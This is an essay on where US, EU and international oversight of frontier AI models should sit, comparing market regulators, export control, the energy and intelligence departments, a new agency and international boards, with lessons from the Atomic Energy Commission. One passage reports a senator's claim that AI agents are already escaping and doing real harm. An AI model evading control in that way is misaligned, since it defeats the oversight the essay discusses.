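| Export-control agency | Transfer to a foreigner | Good, through other departments | Weak if it sits in a trade department | Narrow in the US | Strong over domestic products |
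| Defence, energy or intelligence | A contract or a special statute | Best | Weak, since it also buys or develops AI | Secrecy gets in the way | Through allies |
| New independent agency | Whatever its statute says | Has to be built up | Best on paper | Courts | As for a market regulator |
| International body | Consent of states | Only what states share | Depends on its mandate | Usually none for companies | Widest, if states join |

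A legislature can change most of these entries by statute, but it will have much more trouble changing how an institution behaves once that institution has two conflicting jobs, as the history of American nuclear power shows.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1974

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to put the nuclear programme under civilian control. The commission made bombs and owned all the fissile material, so it had no private industry to regulate until a 1954 law allowed companies to build and run reactors. That law required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to license it for safety, while the commission kept its weapons work.

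The two civilian jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers found too little evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the advisers' report confidential. Trade unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the AEC would examine safety again before letting the reactor operate. Part of the fuel melted in October 1966, but there was no serious release of radioactivity outside the plant.

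The AEC also held back bad news about reactors in general. In 1965 its experts updated the commission's published 1957 estimate of the damage from a worst-case accident and arrived at much higher figures. The public did not see the update until 1973.

Research was probably the most serious problem. The AEC's regulators relied on its reactor development division for safety experiments, and the division's director preferred to spend the money on a new type of reactor. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core. At hearings in 1972, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they shared these doubts.

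The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Another agency took over research and weapons, and became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The NRC had five commissioners with fixed terms, at most three of them from one party. It also had its own research office, so its regulators no longer had to ask the officials promoting nuclear power for experiments.

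The split left other problems in place. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and kept applying the AEC's rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude survived, and that the NRC had not passed on the lessons of a similar incident at another plant in 1977. The weapons plants stayed with the promotional side, which supervised itself while contamination built up at sites such as Hanford in Washington State. Congress created a safety board for these plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations.

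Critics later made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power had made nuclear projects too slow and expensive. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

An AI regulator would start in a weaker position than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. The Atomic Energy Commission understood reactors because it had developed them, and its regulatory staff took that knowledge to the NRC. A few companies have the best knowledge of frontier models. A regulator that keeps its distance from them will find it harder to get that knowledge, so it needs its own researchers and a legal right to examine the models.

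### Proposals for the Commerce Department

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of frontier models to prevent foreign adversaries and criminals from misusing them. Their framework, which Senator Reed's office announced in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, left open which institution should oversee the models and listed several candidates. One was a committee of departments, modelled on the one that reviews foreign investments, which could draw on each department's specialists. Another was the Department of Commerce, which already had standards experts and export licensing officers. A third was the Department of Energy, which had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience handling secrets. The last was a new agency.

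By the end of the year the senators had chosen Commerce. Their bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, according to Senator Hassan's office in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. CAIP, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described an office with 50 technical experts and a Senate-confirmed head. Congress had not passed the bill when its term ended in January 2025.

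Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed Commerce again on 24 September 2026. Their bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Developers would have to share new models with the government before release. Schatz argued that AI agents were already escaping and doing real harm, and that their makers should not regulate themselves (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). About a week later, the sponsors tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

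Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which sets out in detail how a board in Commerce could work with the intelligence agencies:

1. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST works out which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety.
2. At least 21 days before a provider introduces such a model into interstate or foreign commerce, it gives the NSA access, including the weights.
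3. The provider enters the model in a NIST registry, or contests the need to do so.
4. If a provider skips the NSA's review, the Attorney General gives it seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. After that it faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

Commerce, NIST, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would each choose members of the board. Outside experts, including some from AI companies, would also serve on it. Members would need top-secret clearance and could not vote on matters that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

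This design handles classified knowledge better than most, but it gives the government no clear veto. The NSA would offer security guidance, which the bill calls voluntary, and the provider could then release the model whatever the tests found. The clause on fines makes this less clear, because it penalises a provider whose model is available without that guidance. The NSA could perhaps delay a release by not issuing any.

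Other senators were discussing stronger powers, including letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

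In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that NIST write the safety standards and that no covered model reach the public until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for specialised standards for open-source models. Her plan may matter more from January, because the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections.

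A board in the Commerce Department would share the AEC's main defect, because the department exists to promote American business and has run a programme to sell American AI abroad since 2025. Congress could give the board its own budget and researchers, but the same secretary would still be responsible for both AI safety and AI sales. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has less reason to favour the industry. Senators have proposed that it enforce disclosure duties on AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC would probably need help from other agencies to judge how useful a model would be for making weapons.

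### Export control as a permanent home

The Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster than any new regulator could at first. It has investigators, and its rules can apply to American products when foreigners resell them. Its main weakness is that it has no power over domestic misuse.

Another objection is procedural. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had suggested an "FDA for AI", which would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay written after Commerce's June order against Anthropic, opposes that idea but considers the order worse, because officials gave no public reasons and had no published standard. It predicts that companies will delay new models if they cannot tell what might provoke the next order. It favors a statute with clear standards, under civilian control.

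That criticism seems right about the June order, but it does not rule out a better export regime. The encryption rules became much more predictable while Commerce remained in charge of them. The lack of power over domestic users is harder to fix.

The Center for American Progress suggests a power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly an override by Congress. Any of the five institutions could use this power. The override would be hard to use because, since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President can veto.

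### Energy, defence and intelligence departments

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test frontier models. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require the department to set up an evaluation programme. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the department would have 90 days to do so and that developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that only developers whose systems cross a computing threshold would have to take part. The bill sets that threshold at 10^26 operations.

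*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis by a supporter of the bill, argues that the bill is valuable mainly because it would create an institution that keeps the government informed about a fast-changing technology. The institution would do this quite well, because the Energy Department's laboratories can lawfully write a full set of test questions about nuclear weapons. Private testers cannot, since American law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In 2025 the department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones.

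The department also inherited the AEC's promotional role. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, with leading developers as partners. It would therefore be testing the products of companies that it works with and needs to succeed.

Intelligence agencies already have a large role. The NSA decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs a White House task force on superintelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. These agencies have a different conflict of interest. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. The agency may prefer to keep such a model secret even when giving more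 defenders access would make a hospital safer.

Secrecy also weakens the right of appeal, because a company cannot easily rebut evidence it is not allowed to see. Five Democratic senators complained in August about opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Senator Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). A defence or intelligence department therefore seems better suited to advising on restrictions than to imposing them.

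### A new independent agency

Congress could base a new agency's authority on the danger a model poses. Congress's power over interstate commerce probably extends to training a model and using it internally, since both affect a national market. The agency could therefore act before a company offered the model to anyone.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a national regime might grow in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs. Later, they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do for their plants. Rules on protecting model weights would become stricter. Auditors would check large data centres for undeclared training, for example by sending a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean that the chip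 is running unreported work. Finally, the regulator could refuse to authorise a release until independent tests showed that the model and its safeguards were safe enough.

Belfield's plan uses computing power as the trigger because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms made it possible to build dangerous models with less computing power, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

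A new body may still lack independence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a department would have no older mission to protect, but the President could dismiss its secretary at any time.

A commission with fixed terms, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), offers more protection, though less than Congress intended in 1974. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause. A month earlier, the Supreme Court had let him keep members he had dismissed from two employment boards out of office while their lawsuits continued.

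The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would rely partly on licensed private verifiers to assess very large developers. Private firms can hire specialists more easily than a government can, but a verifier that depends on a few rich clients may not want to fail one of them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would therefore require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers are still independent. These reports would reveal a loss of independence but would not give anyone the power to correct it.

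### An international agency or a stability board

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to harmonise and monitor these national regimes. It would start with joint tests by the existing AI safety institutes and later inspect data centres. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to countries whose regimes the agency had not certified. The fourth institution he proposes, a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, would carry out the largest training runs itself.

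The supply of chips is the main source of leverage. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Restricting supply would put pressure on countries that import chips, but very little on the United States, which controls much of the supply and hosts most of the developers. The IAEA has a similar limitation, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material but does not require this of the five recognised nuclear powers. In AI, the United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect.

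The proposed agency would monitor compliance, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Combining oversight with promotion failed at the US Atomic Energy Commission, but there is a better reason for it here, because countries without frontier developers would have little incentive to join an agency that offered them only inspections. The agency could reduce the conflict between the two roles by separating their budgets and giving its inspectors their own director.

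Canada's proposal seems more modest. Prime Minister Mark Carney wants a Technology Stability Board, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB coordinates financial regulators from the world's major economies, including China. It is not based on a treaty and cannot give orders to banks. It publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and national regulators then impose stricter rules on them. An AI board could similarly identify the most dangerous models and leave enforcement to governments. Such a board would be quicker to set up than an inspectorate, but governments that disagreed with it could ignore it.

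International agreement on AI oversight is difficult. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a safety organisation with his international counterparts in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). That month, 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, Prime Minister Mark Carney raised AI governance with President Xi Jinping. They agreed to cooperate more closely, but the Canadian account of the talks named no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

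On 3 December, Solomon said that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

### Sharing the work within the EU

Three kinds of European authority each have part of what a frontier-model regulator needs. The AI Office has legal power over providers, ENISA has expertise in cybersecurity, and national security authorities have intelligence about attackers. The AI Office has few safety staff for its workload. Mills reports that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies. The office also works on innovation, and Uuk says it reported on this work alongside its enforcement at a November meeting.

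The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They therefore want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

Lawmakers could improve this arrangement without changing the treaties:

- They could amend ENISA's founding regulation so that it tests models' hacking ability for the AI Office. The Court's 2006 judgment on ENISA supports this.
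- They could use the EU's trade powers to make national export authorities ask for the AI Office's technical opinion before deciding on a licence for a frontier model.
- National security services could lend the AI Office staff with security clearance and share warnings voluntarily, as they already do with the EU's intelligence analysis centre.

Suppose a French service learned that attackers were using a hosted model against power grids. It could warn the AI Office, which would ask ENISA to test the model, and the Commission could then order the provider to restrict it. If the provider went to court, the Commission would have to justify the order. In *Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice struck down sanctions on a terrorism suspect because the EU institutions produced no evidence for their allegations. The French government might refuse to release its intelligence, so ENISA's test results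 would need to be enough to support the order without it.

The EU would need a treaty change to force national services to hand over secrets, to overrule a government's judgment about its own national security, or to inspect the models that armies and intelligence services use. Every member state would have to ratify the change. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets ministers act by unanimous vote where the treaties provide no specific power, but not in foreign and security policy.

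The Euratom Treaty of 1957 shows what governments might accept. It gave the Commission its own inspectors for civilian nuclear material in the member states, a far more intrusive power than any in the AI Act. Yet the inspections exclude material intended for defence, and in 2005 the Court held that the treaty as a whole does not cover military uses. Governments would probably insist on the same exclusion in a treaty on AI.

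### The five homes in three cases

Three cases make the differences between the candidate institutions clearer: a hosted hacking model that its developer shares with a few partners, such as Mythos; an open-weight model from abroad, such as Kimi K3; and a biological model below the compute thresholds, such as ESM3.

| Home | Hosted hacking model | Foreign open weights | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
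| Market regulator | Can act if partner access counts as supply | Can restrict local hosts and businesses | Can act if the law looks at capability |
| Export-control agency | Can restrict foreign partners | Has little power, except over chips | Can control only unpublished weights |
| Defence, energy or intelligence | Can test it well | Can warn defenders | Can test it, if it has biologists |
| New independent agency | Could act during training | As for a market regulator | Can act if the law looks at capability |
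| International body | Could arrange access for allies | Needs the home country's cooperation | Would need a new mandate |

#### A hosted model for a few partners

The developer keeps the weights, so an order to restrict the model would work. The difficulty is timing, because Warner's July bill would apply only when the model is introduced into interstate or foreign commerce. Giving partners access would probably meet that condition, but purely internal use would not. An independent agency with power over training could act earlier. The NSA is best placed to judge how dangerous the model is, but another body should decide who gets it, because the NSA wants such tools for itself. An international body might also have got ENISA access to Mythos sooner.

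#### Open weights from another country

Only China could have stopped the release of Kimi K3, so an international agreement would help more here than any new agency in Washington or Brussels. A market regulator could order a hosting platform to remove the file and forbid companies to sell services based on it. This would reduce casual use, but a determined criminal would find another copy. Testing was more useful, because the American and British assessment gave defenders a few days' warning.

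#### A biological model below the threshold

Training the largest version of ESM3 took about a hundredth of the computing power that would bring it under the Energy Department bill. The bill therefore gives the department no power over the model, though the department's biologists are well qualified to test it. Warner's July bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no computing threshold, so ESM3 might qualify if tests showed a serious risk to public health. But that bill would send the model to the NSA, which is not known for expertise in biology, and it reserves no seat on the board for the health department.

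The health and agriculture departments already license American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. A better law for dual-use models would use the July bill's definition and have staff from the Department of Energy and the health agencies test the models. It would still do little to control the small version of ESM3, which anyone can download.

### One authority or several overlapping ones

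No single institution does well in all three cases, which is an argument for having several. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication in government can work like a spare part in a machine. If two regulators each missed one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. Overlap also protects against capture by the industry and against a president who disables one agency. A second regulator with its own research budget would have made it harder for the AEC to keep doubts about emergency cooling inside its laboratories.

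The calculation fails when the mistakes have a common cause. Two agencies that rely on the same test results will probably miss the same danger. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that adding guards can make a site less safe, because each may assume that another is watching and any of them could be a thief. Adding testers could likewise make model weights less secure, because every agency that receives a copy gives spies another place to steal it. A second tester should therefore normally examine the model on the developer's servers or in one shared facility.

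Overlapping authorities can also make conflicting demands on a company, as the Pentagon and Commerce did with Anthropic in 2026. Large developers can afford lawyers to deal with several regulators, but small ones may give up. According to Mills, American states passed 131 AI laws in 2024, and a House draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. The override would spare companies some duplication but remove the states' oversight before a federal regulator had proved it could do the job.

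Overlapping authority has fewer drawbacks if several agencies can test models but only one makes the decision. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) works roughly this way. The Treasury chairs it, other departments contribute their own intelligence and expertise, and statutory deadlines limit delay. The committee can clear a purchase, but only the President can prohibit one. A similar committee for frontier models could include the Department of Energy's weapons specialists and the NSA without putting either in charge. It would still need its own statute defining what triggers a review. That statute would also have to let courts review the committee's decisions, which the foreign investment law largely prevents for the President's decisions.
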